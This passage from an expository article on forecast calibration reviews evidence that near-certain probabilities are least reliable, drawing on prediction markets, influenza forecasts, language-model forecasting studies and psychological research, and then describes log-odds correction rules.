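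The longshot result also changes sign depending on how the contracts are grouped. Polymarket puts related questions together under one event. For example, the event "Presidential Election Winner 2024" contained separate questions about Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the average return in three ways:

| How the average is weighted | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
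|---|---|---|
| By money spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every question equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshots can lose on average over questions but gain on average over events. Suppose one event has a single question, on which longshots gain 20%, and another has nine questions, on each of which they lose 10%. The average over the ten questions is a 7% loss, but the average over the two events is a 5% gain. On Polymarket, longshots did worse in events with many questions, which lowers the average over questions. They also did worse in the events where people spent the most money on them, which makes the average weighted by money spent even lower.

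The best weighting depends on what you want to know. Weighting by money shows how buyers of longshots fared, but a few popular events can dominate the result. There is a good case for weighting events equally when judging how far to trust a price, because related questions are not independent evidence. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat this version as secondary because some Polymarket events contain rival answers to one question, while others contain several questions that could all turn out "yes". The result for favourites is more secure, since it is positive under all three weightings.

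These returns correspond to small errors in probability. The average longshot contract cost 1.17 cents. Weighted by the number of contracts bought, longshots paid out about 0.94% of the time, 0.23 percentage points less often than that price implied. This gap becomes a 19% loss because the price is so low. With questions or events weighted equally, longshots paid out about 0.2 points more often than their prices implied. The average return over questions was still negative because percentage returns magnify the errors on the cheapest contracts.

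Favourites on Polymarket paid out 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more often than their prices implied, depending on the weighting, so near-certain outcomes failed slightly less often than stated. By contrast, volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were wrong 16% of the time when they claimed certainty. Part of the gain on favourites may be payment for waiting, since the study does not adjust returns for time, and savings at 4% annual interest earn 0.83% in about two and a half months.

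The largest errors in percentage points were in the middle of the scale. With questions weighted equally, contracts priced just above 35 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those just above 60 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Measuring in points can understate errors at the extremes, because a 1-cent contract can't be overpriced by more than one point. But the errors don't look larger for longshots when measured in odds either. The odds against the average longshot were about 1.25 times as long as its price implied, while the odds in favour of a contract priced just above 60 cents were about 1.4 times as good as its price implied.

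This pattern fits poorly with one of the two main explanations of the bias, that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that if this explanation were right, the distortions would be largest at the ends of the scale. The bias should also appear in every topic, but they found a clear bias in politics and cryptocurrency and none in sports.

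The other main explanation is that some people like longshots and knowingly pay too much for them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so the preference persists. But they lost 22.0% on those purchases, hardly more than the 20.3% that other accounts lost. Experienced traders lost money on longshots too. The losses do not seem to come from one group of people who like longshots, although the study can't rule out other causes, such as disagreement between traders or sellers with better information.

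### Timid prices in politics, extreme prices in weather

Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found a favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi too, using about 300,000 contracts from all of its categories, as Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, reports. An overall bias can hide large differences between topics, though. Le estimated separate calibration slopes for six topics and nine lengths of time before trading closed. The data covered 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. These are some of the Kalshi slopes, where a number above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%:

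| Topic | Under 1 hour before closing | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

If the slope is the only thing wrong with the prices, a political contract priced at 90 cents a few days before closing has about a 98% chance of paying out, while a weather contract at the same price in its last hour has about an 82% chance. Le also fitted curves that don't assume a constant slope, and the direction of each error was the same. At a price of 75 cents, political contracts paid out about 89% of the time and weather contracts about 69% of the time.

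Prices more than a month before closing were too close to 50 cents for every topic except entertainment. Traders' reluctance to tie up money for that long could explain part of this, but it can't explain a slope of 1.83 with less than a week to go, when a contract priced at 70 cents should have cost about 83 cents. Le suggests that political traders hold strong and opposing convictions, and that heavy betting on both sides keeps prices near the middle. This resembles the example of the 100 traders above, whose disagreement made the favourite too cheap. Le suggests that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast.

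The firmest of these findings is that political prices are too close to 50%. Polymarket's political contracts had an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. Political contracts often depend on the same election, and those on the Electoral College had some of the highest slopes (up to 2.87). But prices were also too close to 50% for governors' races and the New York mayoral election, so a single presidential election is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Allowing for related trades made the margins of error about 50 times wider than treating every trade as independent, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between the slopes is noise.

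In Kalshi's political markets, large trades were less well calibrated than single-contract trades, although you might expect large bets to come from well-informed people. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This difference was not reliable on Polymarket, so it may be particular to Kalshi.

Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents because a one-cent change near 0 or 100 cents is a large change in log-odds. The study therefore can't show whether prices of 98 or 99 cents are right. The Polymarket returns cover those prices and suggest that the most extreme prices are, on average, slightly too close to 50 cents.

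The calibration of sports contracts can depend heavily on timing. Moshrefi studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were well calibrated between half an hour and four hours before trading ended, but in the last ten minutes they were far too close to 50 cents. Hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in those ten minutes almost never won. The calibration slope for that period was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and about 4.6 for hockey.

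Moshrefi suggests that people who are about to lose a bet pay too much for the other side as insurance. Part of the effect may also come from measuring time back from the actual end of the game, which traders don't know in advance. If a losing hockey team equalises two minutes before the scheduled finish, the game goes into overtime and ends later, so trades made just before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. This removes many of the comebacks and leaves mostly teams that were behind and stayed behind. It should matter most in a low-scoring sport such as hockey, where the effect was largest.

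### A market with ordered categories

Daily temperature markets have ordered categories, like the earlier inflation example. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers 2,189 daily temperature events from ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026. In each event, traders bet on the highest temperature in one city on one day, usually with seven to 11 ranges to choose from.

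Six hours before the temperature peaked, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. The error for cheap ranges was much smaller. It was largest two days ahead, when they won about 0.9 points less often than their prices implied. Between three and nine hours before the peak, cheap ranges were slightly underpriced, so some of the excess probability that traders put on the favourite belonged to ranges they had almost ruled out.

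This is overconfidence, and it agrees with the low slopes that Le found for Kalshi's weather contracts near closing. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that weather contracts at 90 cents or more were not overpriced on Polymarket. They combined purchases made at all times and used a higher price range, which may explain the different result.

If the hours are counted back from each day's actual peak temperature, the timing could exaggerate this result too. On an ordinary day the temperature peaks in the afternoon, so a price from six hours earlier comes from the morning, when few ranges should cost as much as 75 cents. But if a warm front pushes the temperature to a new high at 11 p.m., the price from six hours earlier comes from 5 p.m., when traders had good reason to think the maximum had passed. Days like this would then supply many of the expensive ranges that lost.

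Qiu and Qiu then tried to correct the prices. They fitted a flexible curve to the 1,585 events up to the end of May and tested it on the 310 events in July. The corrected prices scored slightly better, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. The average log score, for instance, fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445.

Yet betting against the expensive ranges in July would have made money. In 184 hypothetical $10 bets against ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents, placed one to 12 hours before the peak, the range lost 20.7% of the time. The bets returned 51% after fees (95% interval 2% to 103%). A real trader would have earned less, because this calculation ignores the gap between buying and selling prices. The two July results are compatible because very few ranges were this expensive, so correcting their prices could matter to someone who bets on them while barely changing the average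 score for all the events.

The evidence is limited to one type of contract in ten cities, and the test lasted one month. It supports caution about expensive temperature ranges shortly before the peak, but it doesn't show that correcting prices is useless for other ordered categories.

### Influenza models that were wrong mainly in the tails

Statistical models can be overconfident even without human traders. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, in which research teams forecast how many people hospitals will admit with influenza each week. Organisers combine the forecasts into an ensemble by taking the teams' median at each of 23 points of the probability distribution. The ensemble's 95% interval is in effect an extreme forecast, since it leaves only a 5% chance that the true number will fall outside it.

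The true number fell outside the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals much more often than the expected 5% of the time. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts with hospital reports from all 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. In 2021–22, the intervals contained 89.3% of outcomes one week ahead and 83.3% four weeks ahead. In 2022–23, they contained 85.8% and 77.85%, so about 22% of outcomes fell outside the four-week intervals that season.

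The ensemble was much better calibrated in the middle of the distribution. Over all four weeks, its 50% intervals contained 48% of outcomes in the first season and 56% in the second. In 2022–23, the 50% intervals were slightly too wide while the 95% intervals were far too narrow. Widening the whole forecast proportionally would have improved the tails but made the centre worse. This is some of the clearest evidence that forecasts can be overconfident at the extremes when their confidence is roughly right elsewhere.

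Many of the failures happened at the same time. In one week of 2022–23, the 95% intervals of the four-week-ahead forecasts contained only 15% of the outcomes. Admissions rose steeply that autumn, peaked in early December and then fell rapidly, so forecasts for many states could miss at once.

Teams had little past data on hospital admissions because the reporting system dated from the COVID-19 pandemic, which had also disrupted the usual timing of influenza. FluSight's simplest model predicts that next week will be like last week and sets its intervals using earlier week-to-week changes. Its 95% intervals contained only 74% of outcomes in 2022–23, because past changes were a poor guide to how fast admissions would rise and fall that season. We can't tell from two such unusual seasons how overconfident the ensemble would be in a normal year with more data.

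A model could score well and still be overconfident. The model with the best overall score in 2022–23 captured only 78% of outcomes in its 95% intervals. Almost all the other models were overconfident too, and in 2021–22 one model's 95% intervals captured less than 20% of outcomes at all four forecast lengths.

### Language models that overstate their certainty

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state a probability for almost any event. A fair test of them needs questions whose answers were still unknown when the models were trained. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from Kalshi contracts and gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions settled in October and November 2025. Nel showed the models each question with its description and instructed them to be calibrated.

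All five models were overconfident when their confidence was highest. The table shows how often each model's answer was wrong when its confidence was above a given level. Each column includes the forecasts in the columns to its right.

| Model | Wrong when above 70% | Wrong when above 80% | Wrong when above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 24% | 15% |
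| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Kimi-K2 | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 33% | 32% |

A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is above 90%. For most of these models, confidence also did little to predict whether the model was right. Qwen3 was wrong about a third of the time at every confidence level, and Kimi-K2 was wrong slightly more often when it was more confident. But all the models answered the same 300 questions, so a few surprising events could have raised all their error rates.

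Nel's other calibration figures are less reliable. GPT-5.2 was instructed to give the probability that the answer was "yes", but it evidently gave its confidence in its own answer. It answered "no" to 231 questions but stated a probability below 50% only once. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and was right, the scoring treated this as a 95% forecast of "yes" and counted it as a bad mistake. The test therefore does not establish Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because that conclusion relies heavily on GPT-5.2's poor score. The error rates in the table don't have this problem, because they compare the model's answer with the outcome.

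Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have used the scale as instructed, so its results can be broken down by confidence. It made 56 forecasts within about ten points of 0% or 100%, with an average confidence of about 95%. Thirteen of these (23%) were wrong, compared with the three expected at that confidence. Another 48 forecasts had an average confidence of about 85%, and 23% of those were also wrong, so the more confident forecasts were no more accurate. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project showed a similar pattern near the top of the scale.

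Models can also be too optimistic about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then tried to solve them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%).

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
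|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a full proof. Its estimates still had some resolution, since a randomly chosen solved problem would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model needed to lower all of its estimates, including those near 50%, because the real success rate was 10% and even the lowest estimates were far too high. Moving the estimates towards 50% would therefore hardly help. Only one estimate was 90% or above, so the study provides almost no evidence about near-certainty.

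Results are better for sports forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on football matches that could end in a home win, a draw or an away win. The probabilities were not consistently too high or too low. The outcome rated most likely happened in 49.8% of the matches where the models' reported confidence was lowest and 73.1% of those where it was highest. But the calibration curves average the probabilities from all seven versions, which can hide overconfidence in individual models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration, and none beat the betting market.

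### Language models that hedge

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) concludes, contrary to Nel, that language models are too cautious. For example, they may give a probability of 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%, or 95% when the outcome is already certain. The paper's forecasting system makes ten separate attempts at each question, each of which searches the news and produces a probability. Another model then checks the disagreements and combines the results.

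The researchers tested corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. They averaged the ten probabilities and multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3 (about 1.73), a value earlier researchers had proposed. This correction turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, and it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. For the full system, a multiplier of 2.27 worked best on these questions, but the researchers did not adopt it because they had found it using the same questions.

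These results show that the combined forecasts were too close to 50%, but they are weaker evidence about individual models. Averaging a 95% forecast with a 65% forecast gives 80%, which may be too close to 50% even if each forecast was reasonable given the evidence behind it. Human superforecasters' predictions on the same questions also scored best after a similar correction, with a multiplier of 1.72. The underconfidence may therefore come as much from combining forecasts, or from this set of questions, as from anything specific to language models.

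A newer study found that the same correction can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with news search to answer 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten attempts improved it by 6.6%. The correction was applied to forecasts from single attempts, whereas the earlier system used averages. The different results fit the idea that averages are more underconfident than the forecasts that go into them, but the questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

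Access to news could explain part of the disagreement with KalshiBench. Nel's models had only the question and its description, while both ForecastBench systems could look up recent events. A model without recent news may still be as confident as one with it. The usual explanation is that companies train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, but researchers disagree about the effect. Nel suggests that this training rewards confident-sounding answers, while Alur and colleagues suggest that it makes models hedge. Neither study tested its suggestion.

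A language model's confidence can also depend on a question's wording. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite often failed to add up to 100%. They trained a second, smaller model to revise groups of related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them. This reduced that inconsistency by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A rule that makes every forecast more or less extreme could not have done this, because it doesn't compare the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts.

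## Why would confidence fail most at the ends of the scale?

Part of the reason is that errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction. An event that someone rates at 70% may really have a 60% or an 80% chance, so errors at that level can partly cancel out. An event rated at 100% can't have a higher chance, so every error there is overconfidence.

Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 95 of them right, but carelessly reports 100% confidence for half the answers and 90% for the other half. The answers marked 100% will still be wrong about 5% of the time, even though the person's underlying judgment is perfectly calibrated and their average stated confidence is exactly right.

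Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this a scale-end effect. In a two-choice quiz, where the scale runs from 50% to 100%, random slips in stating confidence also cause answers marked 50% to be right more than half the time. The researchers pooled almost 40,000 quiz answers from their own laboratory and fitted a model whose only adjustable parameter was the size of these slips. The model matched the data with a typical error of three percentage points, and the slips had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

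Slips of that size make answers at the top of the scale much less accurate. If people's real confidence were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and they said 100% whenever a slip would take them past it, their claims of certainty would be wrong about 9% of the time.

### The same forecasts can look overconfident and underconfident

For years, two groups of psychologists reported opposite errors. One group gave people evidence from which the correct probability could be calculated, and found that their estimates were too close to 50%. The other group sorted quiz answers by stated confidence and found that it was too extreme. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. People looked underconfident when their judgments were sorted by the true probability and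 overconfident when they were sorted by the stated probability. The researchers then reproduced both effects with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments.

A simple version of the model uses log-odds. Let T be the log-odds that the evidence really supports, and let S be the log-odds that the forecaster states. Across many questions, T follows a normal distribution with mean 0 (a probability of 50%) and variance t². The forecaster adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance s², so S = T + noise. The covariance of T and S is t², and the variance of S is t² + s². Dividing the first by the second gives the expected true value for any stated value:

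E[T | S] = S × t²/(t² + s²)

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is noise. With t = 1.5 and s = 1, it is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. A forecast of 99% has log-odds of 4.60, so the expected true log-odds are 3.18, which corresponds to 96%.

The last step is to average over the remaining uncertainty. Among forecasts stated at 99%, the true log-odds still vary around 3.18, with variance t²s²/(t² + s²), which is also 0.69 here. The true probability can be only a few points above 96% but can be far below it, so averaging lowers the figure from 96% to about 95%. The same steps turn a stated 70% into about 63%.

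Sorting by the true probability reverses the picture. If an event's true chance is 90%, noise of +1 in log-odds produces a forecast of 96%, and noise of −1 produces a forecast of 77%. The average of these is only 86%, so the forecasts look too cautious. The table shows both calculations for the full range of noise:

| Probability | How often events stated at this level happen | Average forecast for events truly at this level |
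|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 67% |
| 90% | 79% | 87% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% |

Events with moderate chances are much more common than near-certain ones, so noise is more likely to have raised a 99% forecast from a moderate level than to have lowered it from an even more extreme one.

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, object that a simpler measure, average confidence minus average accuracy, doesn't depend on how anyone sorts the data. That is true, but noise can affect this measure too. In the example above, forecasters would be 76% confident on average in the outcome they favoured, and it would happen 69% of the time. Noise makes forecasters too sure when it pushes a forecast away from 50%, and makes them favour the wrong outcome when it pushes the forecast across 50%. An average gap of seven points therefore isn't enough to show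 that people are biased.

### Favouring one answer

Many psychologists nevertheless think that bias contributes to overconfidence. One proposal is that people search their memories for reasons to support the answer they already prefer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this on 68 people in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). The participants first answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing.

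Listing reasons reduced overconfidence from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4.0, so more than half of the improvement came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. Writing a reason that supported their answer made almost no difference, which makes sense if people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it reduced overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points. The reduction was not statistically significant, but a separate measure of calibration improved significantly. Participants seem to have found contradicting reasons hard to write, since 11 of the 66 people asked for one wrote mostly or only supporting reasons.

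*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers had difficulty replicating the original result, and proposes a related explanation. When asked whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford or London, you quickly notice which answer feels more familiar, then explain to yourself why it is right. If that explanation seems good enough, you hardly consider the other answer.

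To test this, they asked people to judge each answer separately, as in a true-or-false quiz. Both confidence and overconfidence fell in two experiments. Random error alone doesn't obviously explain the drop, because people's knowledge was the same in both formats. But a new format may also change how people use the scale, so the result is good evidence of a bias but not proof.

### Strong impressions from weak evidence

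Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a different bias in a 1992 article. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, includes an early draft of the article. Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much it can be trusted. A glowing job reference is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer hardly knows the applicant. They argue that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

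Suppose a coin lands on heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and you have to work out which. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If both are equally likely at first, five heads in five tosses give odds of 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Eleven heads in 17 tosses give the same odds, because there are again five more heads than tails, but five out of five looks like stronger evidence. In experiments with samples of different sizes, people were too confident when a small sample was very lopsided and not confident enough when a large sample was only moderately lopsided.

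The draft also describes a test with real behaviour. Students who didn't know each other talked in pairs for five minutes, then played a game in which each could cooperate or try to take advantage of the other. Before playing, they predicted their own choices in ten versions of the game and their partner's choices in another ten. They were about equally confident in both sets of predictions (84% for their own choices and 83% for their partner's). But they were right about themselves 81% of the time and about their partners only 68% of the time, because the conversation had given them a strong impression of their partners but not much information.

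This explanation fits especially well with the Good Judgment Project's finding that claims of near-certainty were least accurate soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least evidence. It also predicts underconfidence when people have a lot of evidence that points only moderately in one direction, so it doesn't imply that every forecast should be less extreme.

### Were the questions unfair?

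Other researchers argued that the fault lay in the quizzes. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggest that people answer a question in one of two ways. If they can remember the answer or work it out by elimination, they say they are 100% sure. Otherwise they look for a clue, and their confidence matches how often that clue has been right in their experience.

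One of their examples is deciding which of two West German cities is larger. When only one of them had a football team in the top division in 1988/89, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this clue should be 91% confident, and will be right 91% of the time if the pairs are chosen at random. But quiz writers like surprising questions. If three out of ten pairs in a quiz are exceptions to the rule, the same person will be right only 70% of the time, despite knowing how reliable the clue normally is.

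Unusually, this theory gives 100% confidence its own source of error, which is faulty memory. In this theory, people claim certainty when they think they remember the answer, so those claims are wrong as often as memory is, however reliable people's clues are. That could explain why people were so often wrong when they were certain in the 1977 and 1980 quizzes. It can't directly explain failed forecasts, because people can't remember something that hasn't happened yet.

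Brenner and colleagues replied that random selection doesn't eliminate overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare the populations of randomly chosen US states, average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%. The gap was larger for harder topics. Brenner and colleagues concluded that overconfidence depends mainly on how hard the questions are, and that people had seemed less overconfident on randomly chosen questions only because those questions were easier.

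Juslin and colleagues then reviewed the results of 130 separate groups of people who had taken two-choice quizzes:

| How researchers chose the questions | Groups | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a defined set, such as all countries | 35 | 73% | 72% | 1 point |
| In some other way, or without saying how | 95 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |

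Confidence was the same in both cases, as the theory predicts, but accuracy differed. Difficulty explained only part of this difference. On quizzes with an average accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was five points when the questions were known to have been chosen at random and ten points otherwise. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter, but people were still overconfident on the harder quizzes when the questions were random.

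### How far the hard-easy effect is an artefact

Juslin and colleagues also questioned the hard-easy effect, the finding that people are more overconfident on harder questions. The ends of the scale contribute to this effect. People who get every question right can't be overconfident, and people who are only guessing can't be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%.

Another problem comes from using the same accuracy figure to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose people take four quizzes on which their true accuracy and their confidence are both 75%. By luck, they score 80% on two and 70% on the other two. The 70% quizzes look harder and people look five points overconfident on them, while the 80% quizzes look easier and people look five points underconfident. The solution is to measure difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

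In the researchers' own data, from randomly chosen questions, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each ten-point drop in accuracy. Correcting for both problems reduced the rise to 2.0 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But the 95% interval ran from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so a substantial hard-easy effect could still exist. The researchers advise caution because each correction relies on assumptions, and errors could build up when the corrections are combined.

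Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges will show it under almost all conditions. If so, we can learn little from observing the effect about which explanation of overconfidence is correct.

This weakens much of the evidence for a general bias towards overconfidence, but the review covers only two-choice quizzes. Juslin and colleagues accept that other tasks may differ, and say that people show a modest bias when they give a range for an unknown number. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains even when researchers choose questions fairly.

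### Misread questions and bold bets

Even a forecaster with perfect judgment will sometimes misread a question, enter a number in the wrong box, or disagree with the organisers about what counts as a "yes". For instance, you might correctly predict that two countries will stop fighting, but be marked wrong because the question required a signed agreement.

These mistakes hardly affect moderate forecasts, but they limit how reliable near-certain ones can be. Suppose they affect 2% of questions, and you are right on half of those by luck. Events you put at 70% will then happen 69.6% of the time, a difference too small to notice. Events you put at 99% will happen about 98% of the time, so your failure rate doubles. Even if you are never wrong for any other reason, you will still fail on 1% of questions. A claim of 99.9% would need a much lower rate of ordinary mistakes, however strong the evidence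 about the event.

Some forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose. Moore and colleagues paid their volunteers for taking part, not for being accurate, but published leaderboards that ranked them by Brier score. Exaggerating makes the expected Brier score worse, but often only slightly. Someone who believes an event has a 90% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 90% and 0.10 for saying 100%, but also expects saying 100% to earn a perfect score nine times out of ten. A forecaster who cares more about topping the leaderboard than about their average score might take that risk.

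This could be one reason for the bold early forecasts in the tournament, but the results don't show why people made them. Some forecasters may have been gambling for a high rank, while others may have trusted a strong first impression.

### Why accuracy might fall at 100%

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time and forecasts of 100% only 84% of the time. An explanation has to show why people's most confident forecasts were less accurate than slightly less confident ones, as well as why people are overconfident.

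Noise of a constant size can't produce this effect. In the log-odds model, the expected true value always rises with the stated value. With t = 1.5 and s = 1, events forecast at 95% happen 86% of the time, those at 99% happen 95% of the time, and those at 99.9% happen almost 99% of the time. The calibration slope also stays nearly constant, at 0.61 for forecasts of 95% and 0.63 for 99%. In the tournament, the slope fell from 0.75 at 95% to 0.36 at 100%, even with 100% treated as 99%.

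Slips of a constant size in percentage points don't make accuracy fall as confidence rises either. In the earlier example with slips of 14 points, claims of 100% were right about 91% of the time, and claims of 95% about 87% of the time. Both kinds of noise flatten the curve, but it still goes up.

Noise could produce a downturn if some forecasters are much noisier than others. Suppose a tournament has careful forecasters, who rarely claim certainty, and erratic ones, who claim it often:

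| Forecasters | Right when they say 95% | Right when they say 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95 of 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Erratic | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Everyone | 101 of 110 (92%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Neither group is less accurate at 100% than at 95%. Their combined accuracy falls because the erratic forecasters make half of the 100% forecasts but only a small share of the 95% forecasts. The tournament figures combine 2,860 people, so the same effect may explain part of the downturn. Comparing each person's accuracy at 100% with their own accuracy at 95% would test this.

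Careless mistakes and wild guesses could have the same effect, but only if they are concentrated at 100%. Suppose such forecasts are right half the time and all other claims of certainty are correct. They would then have to make up 32% of claims of certainty to produce a failure rate of 16%. Because only 7.8% of forecasts claimed certainty, that is just 2.5% of all forecasts. If the same mistakes were spread evenly over the scale, they would barely lower accuracy at 100%.

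Selective memory is a less promising explanation of the downturn. It could make people too sure of their answers but doesn't clearly explain why answers at 100% should be worse than those at 95%. When Koriat and colleagues had people list reasons for and against each answer, most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers marked 90% or higher. If selective memory were the main problem at the top of the scale, listing reasons should have helped most there.

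Griffin and Tversky's theory explains the downturn better if people who claim certainty often have less evidence than people who say 95%. That is plausible soon after a question opens, since someone who has studied it closely is likely to have found at least one way their forecast could be wrong. But the tournament didn't measure how much evidence each forecaster had. The downturn may also be partly due to a few events that surprised many forecasters at once, so we can't tell from the published results which cause mattered most.

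### Does the cause matter to someone using the forecast?

Psychologists have good reason to separate noise from bias. Harvey complains that researchers who explain overconfidence as noise are using "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists originally wanted to explain. But a person who has to act on a forecast sees only the stated number, not whether noise or bias distorted it.

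Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who tells a client she has a 99% chance of winning, when the lawyer's 99% predictions come true only 75% of the time. The client has been misled whether the lawyer is biased or just inconsistent. The forecaster in the log-odds model has no bias, but anyone who hears "99%" should still treat it as about 95%. Shrinking the forecast is therefore justified even if noise is its only flaw.

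The cause does affect how much to shrink, especially when several forecasts are available. If ten forecasters start from the same true log-odds and each adds independent noise, averaging their stated log-odds cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.1. The multiplier rises from 0.69 to 0.96, so the average needs almost no shrinking. But if all ten have overlooked the same reason for doubt, averaging won't remove that error.

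## How can a single extreme probability be corrected?

The simplest correction is to replace a stated probability with how often the forecaster has been right at that level. But few forecasters have made enough forecasts at exactly 99% to give a reliable figure. Most methods therefore fit one rule to a forecaster's whole record and apply it to every forecast. The rules differ most in how they adjust probabilities near 100%.

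### Multiplying the log-odds

The standard rule is a straight line in log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The multiplier b is the calibration slope. A value below 1 shrinks forecasts and a value above 1 extremizes them. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a forecast of 99% goes from log-odds of 4.60 to 3.22, which is 96.1%, and a forecast of 70% becomes 64%. When a = 0, the same rule for probabilities is:

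new p = pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

Uday Karmarkar used this one-parameter form in 1978 to describe how people weigh probabilities when they make choices, and other researchers later used it to correct forecasts.

The other number, a, raises or lowers every forecast. The language model that predicted it would solve 62% of a set of open mathematical problems solved only 10%. With b = 1, correcting 62% to 10% requires a large negative a of −2.7.

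When b is below 1, a also determines where forecasts shrink to. If a = 0, they shrink towards 50%, which is often the wrong place. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% chance of rain is a bold forecast there, even though it is close to 50%. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, it would rise to 43%, further from the usual rate. Forecasts shrink towards the usual rate instead if a is (1 − b) times that rate's log-odds, which here is 0.3 × −2.20, or −0.66. The forecast then falls from 40% to 28%.

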